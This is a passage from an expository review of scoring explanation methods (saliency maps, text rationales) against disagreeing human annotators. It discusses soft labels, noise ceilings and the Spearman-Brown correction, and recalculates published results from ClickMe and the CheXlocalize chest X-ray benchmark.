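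He reports that STAPLE does especially badly on small regions. In simulated images where the true region was known, its Dice score was 0.281 when the region filled 5 per cent of the image and 0.046 when it filled 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.841 and 0.556 for majority voting. He attributes the failure to a feedback loop that ends up classifying everything as background. But an empty reference would have a Dice score of zero, so a reference that includes far too much could explain the scores at least as well. He recommends majority voting for up to ten readers, particularly for small structures. The simulated readers may make different errors from real ones, but many lesions in chest X-rays are small enough for his warning to be relevant.

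Like majority voting, the usual form of STAPLE ignores neighbouring pixels. Mittmann and colleagues used it to merge pathologists' outlines of Gleason patterns before asking other pathologists to mark the features. In 19 cases, the merged areas were too small or fragmented to make biological sense, although the individual outlines did. The researchers replaced each of these merged results with the single pathologist's outline closest to it.

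These problems concern what researchers do with the outlines after collecting them, so they are not a reason to go back to one reader. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a recommendation from European radiology and cancer research organisations, advises combining as many manual outlines as possible.

### Keeping the disagreement in soft labels

A *soft label* records the share of annotators who chose each option. In the effusion example, A's 40 squares have a value of 1, the 12 squares of haze have 2/3, and B's other 28 squares have 1/3. The reference now includes the disagreement about the haze, but it also includes B's slips, which have the same value as the 25 squares over the heart that B marked on purpose.

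Soft labels assume that the annotators are a fair sample of informed opinion, and three people are a very small sample. If half of all radiologists would mark a square, three chosen at random will be unanimous a quarter of the time. Soft labels also don't record which marks came from the same annotator. If one annotator marks only the left patch and another marks only the right, both patches get 0.5, the same values they would get if one annotator had marked both and the other had marked neither.

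Mittmann and colleagues compared soft labels with majority votes for training their prostate cancer model. They trained models to recognise features such as poorly formed glands, converted the predicted features to Gleason patterns, and measured macro Dice, the average Dice score across classes. With cross-entropy, a standard training objective, models trained on soft labels scored 0.625 and models trained on majority votes scored 0.168, each averaged over three training runs.

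The majority-label models scored only 0.168, so they must have failed on most of the classes. The gap between soft and majority labels was much smaller in other comparisons. Models trained directly on the Gleason patterns did about equally well with either kind of label. On the features themselves, majority labels did only slightly worse.

The order in which the researchers combined the information may explain part of the difference, because voting on detailed features can discard agreement about the broader pattern. Suppose two pathologists assign a pixel to different features of pattern 4 and a third labels it benign. A vote on the features has no winner, so the pixel drops out of the training data, although two of the three pathologists agree that it shows pattern 4. A soft label keeps all three opinions, and adding up the two features gives pattern 4 a share of 2/3. Such pixels are common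 in this collection.

The soft-label models did better even though the macro Dice score used majority votes as its reference. Mittmann and colleagues comment that evaluation in this field and the images shown to pathologists still depend on hard labels (labels with a single winner). Suppose one of three pathologists identifies dead tissue in an area and a model gives dead tissue a probability of exactly one third. The model has reproduced the pathologists' opinions perfectly, but a majority-vote score doesn't reward it for including the minority opinion, and a coloured map that shows only the most likely feature omits that opinion.

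The researchers also used two scores that take the shares into account, a version of Dice for soft labels and a score based on the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. If two pathologists choose one feature and the third chooses another, a prediction of 2/3 for the first feature and 1/3 for the second has a total difference of 0. A prediction that assigns 1 to the first feature and 0 to the second has a total difference of 2/3, although both predictions match the majority vote.

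### Training on different versions of the same rationales

Muscato and colleagues made a similar comparison for text. They trained classifiers on the HateXplain and HateBRXplain collections of offensive posts, using several versions of the human rationales. The hard version kept the words that a majority of annotators had highlighted. Other versions used the union of the highlighted words, a random sample of words, all the words in the post, or the share of annotators who had highlighted each word.

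The table gives results for SRA, one of their two training methods. SRA trains a model to label posts while concentrating its *attention*, the internal weights it gives to words, on the words in the rationale. Those weights also serve as the model's explanation. The two ERASER variants of token F1 are IoU-F1, which is based on IoU, and AUPRC, which covers all cut-offs.

| Rationales used for training | HateXplain: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
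|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

The best IoU-F1 on HateXplain came from training on random words. This is strange, because a model trained on random words should not match human rationales better than one trained on the rationales themselves. It would be less strange if the random words were drawn from those that annotators had highlighted, since they would still contain good evidence, but Muscato and colleagues say only that the words were randomly sampled.

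The result is also fragile. Random words led the majority vote by only 0.018 with a single fixed random seed, so another training run might reverse the order. The other two scores on HateXplain do not support the result, and random words had the lowest AUPRC in the table. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, majority rationales scored far higher on IoU-F1.

The definition of IoU-F1 may be part of the explanation. The paper's main text describes a score with a threshold, such as an IoU of 0.5, so a small change in a rationale can turn a failure into a match. The appendix instead gives the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which would make IoU-F1 the same as token F1 for any one post. That is hard to reconcile with the large differences in the table.

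Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally do better, but they count the union and the random words among them. Good scores for random words are poor evidence that preserving annotators' opinions helps. The truly soft version did lead on two of the three HateXplain scores, but it also used soft labels for the posts, so the rationales may not fully explain its lead. A second soft version with a different training objective reached an IoU-F1 of only 0.372, which suggests that the objective matters at least as much as the rationales.

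In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared union and intersection rationales on HateXplain. They trained four language models with and without guidance from the rationales, three times each, and measured how much the guidance improved F1 for predicting the posts' labels.

| Model | Improvement with union | Improvement with intersection | Approximate final F1, union | Approximate final F1, intersection |
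|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1% | −1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pythia | 7% | 3% | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| ModernBERT | 22% | 14% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo | 2% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Kamp and colleagues conclude that disputed words are useful for training, since the improvement was mostly larger with the union. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show that the final F1 was no higher with the union for any model and slightly lower for Pythia and ModernBERT.

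The improvements were larger where the unguided model scored lower. ModernBERT's F1 without guidance was 0.499 in the union comparison and 0.547 in the intersection comparison. The unguided models did not use the rationales, so this difference probably comes from random variation between training runs.

The models also kept more of their confidence when they saw only the union words than when they saw only the intersection. Part of that advantage arises simply because the union leaves more of the post in place. A rationale that is useful for training also may not be the best reference for judging an explanation.

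### When the reference changes the ranking

One of Muscato and colleagues' examples shows how the choice of reference can reverse a comparison between models. In the post about supporters of illegal immigration described earlier, four words were highlighted by all three annotators, six by at least two, and nine by at least one. The model trained on majority rationales picked exactly the six majority words, and a model trained on soft rationales picked exactly the nine words of the union.

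The table shows the IoU of each model's rationale with four possible references. For the soft reference, IoU is the sum of the smaller value for each word divided by the sum of the larger value.

| Reference | Model trained on majority rationales | Model trained on soft rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection (4 words) | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Majority vote (6 words) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Union (9 words) | 0.67 | 1.00 |
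| Soft (9 words with shares) | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Each model scores perfectly against one reference and clearly loses against another. This post shows that a majority-vote reference can penalise a model for including words that an annotator considered good evidence. Muscato and colleagues chose the post as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

The same can happen with heat maps. In the effusion example, the smaller region, from the high cut-off, fitted A's outline better, and the larger one, from the low cut-off, fitted B's better. A's outline is now the intersection and B's is the union, so the two references rank the regions in opposite orders. Suppose that the regions came from two different explanation methods and that the larger one covers all the haze. The larger region then also scores higher against the majority vote, with an IoU of 0.52 compared with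 0.42. A researcher who has kept the three original outlines, rather than only the merged one, can discover this reversal in a few minutes.

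## What is the highest score an explanation could reach?

When annotators disagree, no explanation can match all of them, so even a perfect explanation will lose points against their annotations. The *ceiling* is the expected score of the best possible explanation against a given reference, under stated assumptions about the annotators. The *human benchmark* is the score that other annotators, who did not help make the reference, get against it. The ceiling is usually higher than the human benchmark, though researchers often treat the two as the same.

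### Does agreement between annotators set the limit?

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the belief that a system cannot agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. They quote six papers that state this belief, some by prominent researchers. None of the six cites a source, and a professional literature search service could not find one either.

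The search found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Their median score was 0.836, and the median agreement was 0.75. Boguslav and Cohen were looking for counterexamples, so these figures don't show how common such systems are. Across all the systems they collected, the median score was only 0.64.

Some of the comparisons also set F1 against kappa, which is fair only when most of the material is unmarked, and in these cases it was not. One of the papers is about detecting deception in real trials, where the annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. Scoring above a kappa that low means little, since coin tosses would get about half the answers right.

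Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same statistic for people and models. In their simulation, each item was a single number, and two annotators were more likely to answer yes when the number was higher. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their answers. On 100 new items, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

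The model agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other because it always gave the likelier answer. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators would answer yes to an item. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but a model that always answers yes would agree with a randomly chosen annotator 70 per cent of the time.

Richie and colleagues then tried 54 combinations of more realistic conditions, and the model beat the annotators' agreement in most of them. It did especially well when one annotator said yes more readily than the other, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Whenever the annotators' agreement was higher than the model's score, the annotators were using information the model lacked. In all but one of those combinations, the model's answers were also partly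 random.

Coarse heat maps such as Grad-CAM's similarly lack information, so they may well match a radiologist's outline less closely than two radiologists' outlines match each other. This limit comes from the method, and a sharper map could score higher.

### Yes-or-no annotations with independent errors

Suppose two annotators record whether a concept, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung, is present in each of a set of images. Each annotator is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81 per cent of the images and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they agree with each other on 82 per cent. But an explanation that is always right agrees with each annotator on 90 per cent.

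Chance agreement is 50 per cent in both comparisons, so kappa is 0.64 between the annotators and 0.80 between the truth and either annotator. More generally, if each annotator is right with probability a, their kappa with the truth is 2a − 1 and their kappa with each other is (2a − 1)². A researcher who can measure only the agreement between annotators can estimate the ceiling by taking the square root of their kappa with each other.

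The rule is only approximate when the concept is rare. If the concept is present in 10 per cent of the images and the annotators are still right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of image, kappa is 0.39 between two annotators and 0.59 between an annotator and the truth. The rule gives 0.62, the square root of 0.39, for the second figure.

It takes at least three annotators to show whether one is better than another. Three are enough if their errors are independent and the two answers are equally common. Suppose kappa is 0.72 between A and B, 0.63 between A and C, and 0.56 between B and C. Then A's kappa with the truth is the square root of 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, which is 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.80 for B and 0.70 for C.

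Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy without assuming that the annotators are independent. They assume only that an annotator is at least as likely to be right when another annotator is right. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the square of their average accuracy. If they agree 82 per cent of the time, their average accuracy is therefore at most about 91 per cent, the square root of 0.82. This is close to the 90 per cent in the example.

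The highest possible score rises when the reference combines several annotators' labels. A majority of three annotators, each right 90 per cent of the time, is right 97.2 per cent of the time, so a perfect explanation would score 97.2 per cent against it. A fourth annotator of the same quality would score 87.8 per cent. An explanation could therefore beat the fourth annotator by several points and still have room to improve.

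### Correlations and averaged annotations

When both the explanation and the annotation give every pixel a number, researchers often compare them by correlation. If each annotator's map is the true map plus independent random noise, the correlation r between two annotators' maps is the share of the variation in one annotator's map that comes from the true map. The correlation between the true map and one annotator's map is then √r, because only one of those two maps contains noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the ceiling on the correlation, which it calls by its usual name, the noise ceiling.

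Averaging the maps of k annotators divides the variance of the noise by k. The correlation between two such averages, each from a different group of k annotators, is

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The *Spearman-Brown formula* gives r_k, the reliability of a map averaged over k annotators, and the highest correlation an explanation could reach with that map is √r_k. If two annotators correlate at 0.40, this ceiling is 0.63 against one annotator's map and 0.88 against an average of five.

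Researchers often split the annotators into two halves at random and correlate the halves' average maps. If that correlation is r, the ceiling on an explanation's correlation with the average map of all annotators is √(2r / (1 + r)), as given in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026).

Agreement between raters can be far below the ceiling. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked, with about 7.4 ratings per image. The study reports a ceiling of 0.737 for correlation with the average rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a correlation of only about 0.14 between two people's ratings. The model's correlation with the average rating was 0.262, about 35 per cent of the ceiling. Its correlation with a single rating was 0.125, close to the figure for two people, so treating agreement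 between raters as the limit would suggest that the model had almost no room to improve.

Papers that give the right formula sometimes still use the uncorrected agreement between people as the ceiling. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) cites a formula that corrects for noise but presents the correlation between two halves of its human participants as the ceiling. If that correlation were 0.64, a perfect model would correlate at 0.80 with either half, which is above the stated ceiling.

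Explanations can be noisy too, for example if a method gives different maps when researchers retrain the same model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations* accounts for this by multiplying the reliability of the human ratings by the reliability of the model's predictions before taking the square root. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the maximum falls from 0.89 to 0.63. The lower maximum is useful for testing whether people and models share an underlying pattern, but it is too lenient for judging an explanation that someone will rely on, because the method's instability isn't counted against it.

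### Outlines

For outlines, the highest possible score depends on how the readers err. Suppose the true region is a circle of radius 1, and two readers draw circles with the same centre but radii of 0.9 and 1.1. The Dice score between the two readers' circles is 2 × 0.81 / (0.81 + 1.21) = 0.80. The true circle scores 0.895 against the smaller circle and 0.905 against the larger one, an average of 0.90.

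These readers make opposite errors, which favours the truth because it then lies halfway between them. The table shows other ways two readers could reach the same level of agreement.

| How the readers err | Dice between readers | Average Dice of the true region with a reader |
|---|---|---|
| One draws too small and the other too large (0.9 and 1.1) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Each misses a different random fifth of the region | 0.80 | 0.89 |
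| Each reader's radius varies independently around the true one | 0.80 | about 0.86 |
| Both draw too large (1.2 and 1.47) | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the second row, "different" means that the readers miss parts independently, so they miss some of the same parts by chance. The third row assumes small errors that follow a bell curve. On average, two such readers differ from each other 1.41 times as much as either differs from the truth.

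If neither reader is biased towards larger or smaller outlines, a Dice of 0.80 between them suggests a ceiling between 0.86 and 0.90. The last row shows how wrong that estimate can be when the readers share a bias, for example when both draw the outline too wide. A map that marked the lesion exactly would then agree with the readers less than they agree with each other.

### Recalculating the scores in ClickMe

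The choice of ceiling changes the results of a well-known comparison between people and neural networks. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from ClickMe, a game in which people mark the parts of a photograph that they think matter most for recognising the object. A neural network then tries to identify the object from those parts alone. Fel and colleagues averaged the players' marks into one map per photograph and compared these maps with gradient-based saliency maps from 84 networks.

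Fel and colleagues also split the players into random halves 1,000 times. The halves' maps correlated at 0.66 on average, and they divided every network's correlation by this figure. The best network scored 38 per cent alignment with humans, which implies a correlation of about 0.25 before the division.

But 0.66 measures how well one half of the players matches the other half, while the networks' maps were compared with the average of all the players. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the full average a reliability of 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80, so the ceiling is √0.80, or about 0.89. A correlation of 0.25 is about 28 per cent of that ceiling. If 0.66 were used as the ceiling instead, a perfect map would score about 135 per cent.

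Fel and colleagues do not report the 28 per cent figure, which is calculated from the published numbers. The calculation assumes that the players' errors are independent and equally large in both halves. It is approximate because it applies formulas for ordinary correlations to an average of rank correlations. The correction multiplies every score by the same factor, so the order of the networks stays the same. For one network that Fel and colleagues trained to match the human maps, it lowers alignment from 72.6 to about 54 per cent.

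*Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), a study of components inside neural networks, also divides by the reliability of half-samples, but warns that the result is a diagnostic, not a calibrated estimate.

Comparing scores only with a ceiling can make a poor explanation look good, because some agreement comes from habits unrelated to the particular image. Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so ClickMe players tend to mark the middle. Fel and colleagues tested this by averaging the ClickMe maps into one general map and comparing it with the maps of individual photographs. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this general map, although it contains no information specific to any one photograph.

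Researchers therefore also need a floor, which is the score of an explanation that ignores the individual case. They can then report (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). The paper's text does not give the ClickMe floor, but if it corresponded to a correlation of 0.18, the best network would have covered only about 10 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling, instead of 28 per cent of the distance from zero to ceiling. Scores for locating enlarged hearts need a floor for the same reason, as Qiu's fixed box showed.

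### When annotators make the same mistakes

Annotators who trained together or followed the same instructions may make the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no items, make the same mistake on 5 per cent, and otherwise err independently. They agree with each other on 90.5 per cent of items, slightly more often than either is right. An explanation that copies the shared mistakes and is otherwise right agrees with each annotator on 95 per cent.

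The square-root rule also gives 95 per cent here, which is still the highest possible score, but the explanation that achieves it is wrong on 5 per cent of the items. Agreement figures cannot show this, because they are the same whether annotators agree on the truth or on a mistake.

Errors can be correlated even in very simple tasks. Xu and colleagues asked ten people to name the most common colour or shape in images of 20 to 40 objects. On average, a person named the right colour 83.6 per cent of the time, and 85.0 per cent when another person was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2 and 58.6 per cent. These differences correspond to correlations of only about 0.1, but people counting shapes have far fewer shared conventions than radiologists from the same department.

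A very high score can mean that a model is reproducing the labellers' errors. *TamilEOT* (2026), a collection of recordings labelled by whether a speaker has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1 per cent of its test labels are correct, so a model that scored much higher would have to be matching some of the incorrect ones. The estimate comes from one listener's review of 197 clips, and that listener was wrong about three of them. The study's best model scored 86 per cent, far too low for this to be a concern.

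Shared errors also weaken claims that a model is better than people. Xu and colleagues calculated that the average annotator's accuracy on one language inference dataset was at most about 88 per cent. Since one model matched the annotators' majority label 91.9 per cent of the time, they concluded that it was more accurate than the average annotator. That conclusion also assumes that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the majority's mistake. A model trained on labels from similar annotators may well have learned their mistakes.

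### When experts fall into two camps

Experts sometimes disagree because the image supports two readings, not because any of them made an error. Suppose three of five experts mark one region as the evidence and two mark a separate region of the same size. An explanation that highlights the majority's region has a Dice score of 1 with three experts and 0 with two, or 0.60 on average. An explanation that highlights both regions scores 0.67 with every expert, so it gets the higher average even though no expert marked both.

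| Region highlighted | Average Dice with the five experts | Average IoU with the five experts | Dice with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's region | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both regions | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Highlighting both regions gives a higher average Dice score than highlighting only the larger camp's region whenever that camp has less than two thirds of the experts, but it does not give a higher average IoU. The two scores always rank explanations in the same order against a single outline, but they can rank them differently when researchers average over several outlines.

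A majority vote removes the reward for hedging, but it also hides the minority's reading, which a soft label would preserve. Reporting the score against each expert shows whether an explanation hedges. If five experts split three to two, a hedged explanation gets five middling scores, while one that commits to the majority's reading gets three perfect scores and two zeros.

Yes-or-no labels and other plain categories have a simpler ceiling when experts disagree. As Inoshita (2026) explains in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, the best strategy for matching one randomly chosen annotator is to give the most popular answer for each item. The ceiling is therefore the share of annotators who give that answer, averaged over the items. An item on which annotators split three to two contributes 0.60.

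The ceiling for an item is the share of people who would choose the most common answer, and a few annotators give a poor estimate of that share. If the wider population is evenly split on a yes-or-no item, the true ceiling for that item is 0.50. But three annotators can only be unanimous or split two to one, and the share choosing the more common answer averages 0.75. Small panels therefore overstate agreement and make the estimated ceiling too high.

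For GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 annotators each, Inoshita estimated the highest accuracy possible with seven categories of emotion. The raw vote shares gave a ceiling of 74 per cent, while a method that corrects for small samples gave 61 per cent. A widely used classifier scored 61 per cent, so it was either 13 points below the ceiling or already at it, depending on the estimate.

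Careless labels push the estimate the other way, because they make people look more divided than they are. When Inoshita varied the estimation method and how such noise was handled, the estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable ranged from 38 to 103 per cent. A share above 100 per cent is impossible, so the estimated ceiling was too low in that case. Inoshita's only firm conclusion is that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

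Other researchers have also estimated ceilings that were too low. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error on yes-or-no items by averaging the share of annotators who chose the less popular answer. This works if the shares are exact, but *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows a case where the estimated minimum was higher than the error an image model had achieved.

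### What would a typical expert score?

Simulation can help estimate the maximum for scores that have no simple formula. Foley (2018) used it in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* on 343 web pages that annotators had rated for controversy. The score was AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen controversial page above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. For each page, Foley drew one of the annotators' labels at random as the system's answer and another as the truth. The median AUC over 10,000 runs was 0.852, or 0.890 when the average label served as the truth.

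The best published system had already reached 0.856, so Foley concluded that researchers should be sceptical of any further improvement on these pages. But the simulated system behaves like one more annotator, so its score is a human benchmark. A system that learned the typical answer for each page could beat it, as the model did in Richie and colleagues' simulation. The benchmark may also be somewhat too high, because the simulated system's answers come from the same labels that make up the ground truth.

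Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, derive formulas for what a typical expert would score against a majority label. They assume that the expert gives the majority's answer with probability p, where p is the share of annotators in the majority, and that answers to different items are independent. The expert's expected accuracy is then simply p. If the majority answer is yes for a share m of the items, the expected F1 is

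F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

The numerator is twice the rate of correct yes answers, and the 1 − p in the denominator is the expert's total error rate. When p is 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half of the answers are yes, 0.64 if a tenth are, and 0.15 if a hundredth are. So even a good expert would get a low F1 on a concept that appears in few images.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the formulas on 500 X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists supplied the reference, and three others supplied the human scores. The researchers also tested several general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced. The table shows the results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

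| Reference radiologists in the majority | X-rays | Expected accuracy | Other radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy | Other radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

For unanimous cases, Elangovan and colleagues used 0.97 instead of 1, because a sixth radiologist might still disagree. Where four of the five agreed, the other radiologists did 10 points better than the formula predicts. Five votes give only a rough estimate of p, and a four-to-one split can easily happen even when nearly all radiologists would give the same answer.

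Gemini 3 had a slightly higher F1 than the other radiologists on X-rays that split the reference radiologists three to two, but it was 22 points behind them on X-rays where the reference radiologists all agreed. An average over a collection with many disputed cases could hide much of this weakness.

The contrast seems even greater for enlarged hearts. Gemini 3's overall F1 was 0.66 and the other radiologists' was 0.68, but on the unanimous cases the scores were 0.35 and 0.70. But only about 6 of those 162 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few different answers could change the F1 considerably. Accuracy differed much less, at 0.91 and 0.98.

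When p is 0.6, a model that always gave the majority's answer would score 100 per cent. Elangovan and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say that any classifier, human or machine, has an expected accuracy of 60 per cent at that value. That is the expected score of someone who follows the majority 60 per cent of the time.

Even without access to the panel's votes, the model could match the majority more often than a typical expert does. Suppose 60 per cent of all radiologists would say yes to a case, and five of them vote. The majority votes yes 68 per cent of the time, so a model that always outputs yes matches it that often. Another radiologist matches it only 54 per cent of the time (0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.32). In this example, 54 per cent is the human benchmark and 68 per cent is the ceiling.

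This also answers Elangovan and colleagues' objection to Richie and colleagues that models may beat annotator agreement on uncertain items by chance. Chance can produce such a result in one test of 100 items, but Richie and colleagues' figures are averages over 100 simulations, and the model's lead was far too consistent to be luck.

The advice to report results separately by level of agreement is still sound and applies to explanations too. When readers' outlines barely overlap, a good map and a poor one may get similar scores. The difference between them is easier to see when the outlines nearly coincide, though those cases may also be the easiest to explain.

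## How have explanation methods scored beside human experts?

Saporta and colleagues introduced the first human benchmark for saliency maps across many chest X-ray findings, using a set of outlined images called CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM's overlap score was about a quarter below the radiologists' on average, but for one finding it was more than twice theirs. We need to know how the radiologists made their outlines to interpret either result.

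### How CheXlocalize set its human benchmark

The test images were 668 chest X-rays of 500 patients at Stanford Hospital. Five radiologists had already agreed on the findings in each image. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten kinds of finding, including enlarged hearts, tubes and pacemakers, and their outlines became the reference. A separate panel of three radiologists certified in Vietnam, with 9 to 18 years of experience, outlined the same findings under the same instructions and marked the most representative point of each. The panel's scores against the reference are the human benchmark.

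Everyone who drew outlines had been told which findings were present, so the benchmark measures only how well radiologists agree on where a finding is. They would probably have agreed less if they had also had to detect it. Similarly, the network's false alarms don't lower the saliency maps' main scores, because those scores cover only X-rays that show the finding.

Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and an occlusion method. Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best, so they compared that combination with the radiologists. They averaged each map over several trained versions of the network. Maps from a single version had a lower IoU for every finding, so one network's map would usually score lower than the published results.

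Grad-CAM's average IoU was 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists', and its average hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. Both figures are percentages of the radiologists' scores, so if the radiologists' average IoU were 0.50, Grad-CAM's would be 0.38.

The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2 per cent below the radiologists'. The test set has only 14 X-rays with a lesion, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 59 to 88 per cent, but even 59 per cent is a large gap. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. Its maps had only 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 2,000 pixels wide each cell is about 143 pixels wide.

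The network recognised tubes and other devices well, ranking an X-ray with a device above one without it 96.9 per cent of the time. The radiologists' hit rate for devices was above 0.9, so they rarely disagreed about where the devices were. Yet Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.355 and its IoU was 0.163. Disagreement between experts cannot explain scores that low, although the scores do not show whether the network or the saliency method was at fault.

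The radiologists' own overlap was modest. Their best average IoU for any finding was 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

Saporta and colleagues also found that maps overlapped better with the reference when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Part of this correlation comes from how they calculated overlap. If the network's probability for a finding was below a cut-off, they replaced the map's region with an empty one, which scores zero on any X-ray that shows the finding. In the hit-rate analysis, which did not use this step, the correlation appeared for only four of the ten findings.

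### Why did Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on two findings?

Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1 per cent higher than the radiologists' for consolidation, and also significantly higher for atelectasis. Taken literally, these results would mean that a map with 196 cells shows the extent of diseased lung better than a radiologist can.

The hit rates help explain what happened. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) lists them for nine of the ten findings, beside results for GPT-5, a language model that can also read images. The last column gives the hit rate of a randomly chosen cell in an 8 by 8 grid.

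| Finding | X-rays | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | GPT-5 | Random cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 175 | 97% | 90% | 72% | 16% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart and central chest) | 297 | 96% | 82% | 90% | 20% |
| Atelectasis | 177 | 87% | 50% | 49% | 10% |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 83 | 77% | 75% | 64% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion | 120 | 72% | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Airspace opacity | 309 | 56% | 50% | 37% | 9% |
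| Consolidation | 35 | 51% | 74% | 40% | 10% |
| Lung lesion | 14 | 85% | 29% | 36% | 9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 10 | 100% | 39% | 20% | 8% |

Grad-CAM's advantage disappears for atelectasis. The radiologists' chosen point fell inside the reference 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the map's hottest point. The two panels therefore mostly agreed on where the collapsed lung was, and the low IoU must come largely from differences in how much of it they outlined.

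A difference in outlining habits could produce this pattern. Suppose the reference covers 100 squares and a benchmark radiologist outlines only the densest 20 of them. All 20 are correct, but the IoU is only 0.20. A map that covers 200 squares, 80 of them inside the reference, has a higher IoU of 80/220, or 0.36, even though 120 of its squares are wrong. A radiologist who reviewed the real maps found that the highlighted regions tended to be larger than the experts' outlines and often merged separate patches into one.

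Consolidation is different because the radiologists' hit rate was also low. About half of their points fell outside the reference, so the two panels often disagreed about where the consolidation was. Grad-CAM's hit rate was higher, at 74 per cent. This measure counts only a map's hottest point, so a broad map has no advantage. Hedging between several possible sites is also unlikely to explain a doubled IoU, since in the earlier example of two camps it raised the average Dice score but not the average IoU. However, only 35 X-rays showed consolidation, and Saporta and colleagues did not find Grad-CAM's higher hit rate statistically significant.

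The more likely explanation is that radiologists disagree about which areas to call consolidation. In CheXlocalize, they knew that an X-ray showed consolidation but still had to decide which of several hazy areas it was. Their hit rates were lowest for consolidation and airspace opacity, the broader category that includes it. Fytas and colleagues traced similar disagreements to missing patient histories.

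The two panels may also have learned different conventions. Saporta and colleagues mention regional differences in training and the lack of clinical context as possible reasons for the low overlap between radiologists in general. They do not test whether either caused the reversal, so both explanations of the reversal are conjecture, as is the idea that the benchmark panel drew smaller outlines.

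Researchers could test the role of drawing conventions by using the benchmark panel's outlines as the reference instead. IoU is symmetric, so the overlap between any two radiologists would stay the same, but Grad-CAM's score could change. If Grad-CAM's lead disappeared, the lead had depended on how the first panel drew its outlines.

Grad-CAM's IoU for consolidation is well above the CheXlocalize human benchmark, which Gosai and colleagues describe as a ceiling. But that human score was low and was measured against one panel's outlines, so Grad-CAM did not show superhuman skill at finding consolidation.

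### Newer models on chest X-rays

Gosai and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, GPT-5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced, and MedGemma, a medical model from Google. They laid the 8 by 8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. A cell counted as a hit if at least half of it lay inside the reference. For radiologists and Grad-CAM, a hit required a single point inside the reference, so the comparison is approximate.

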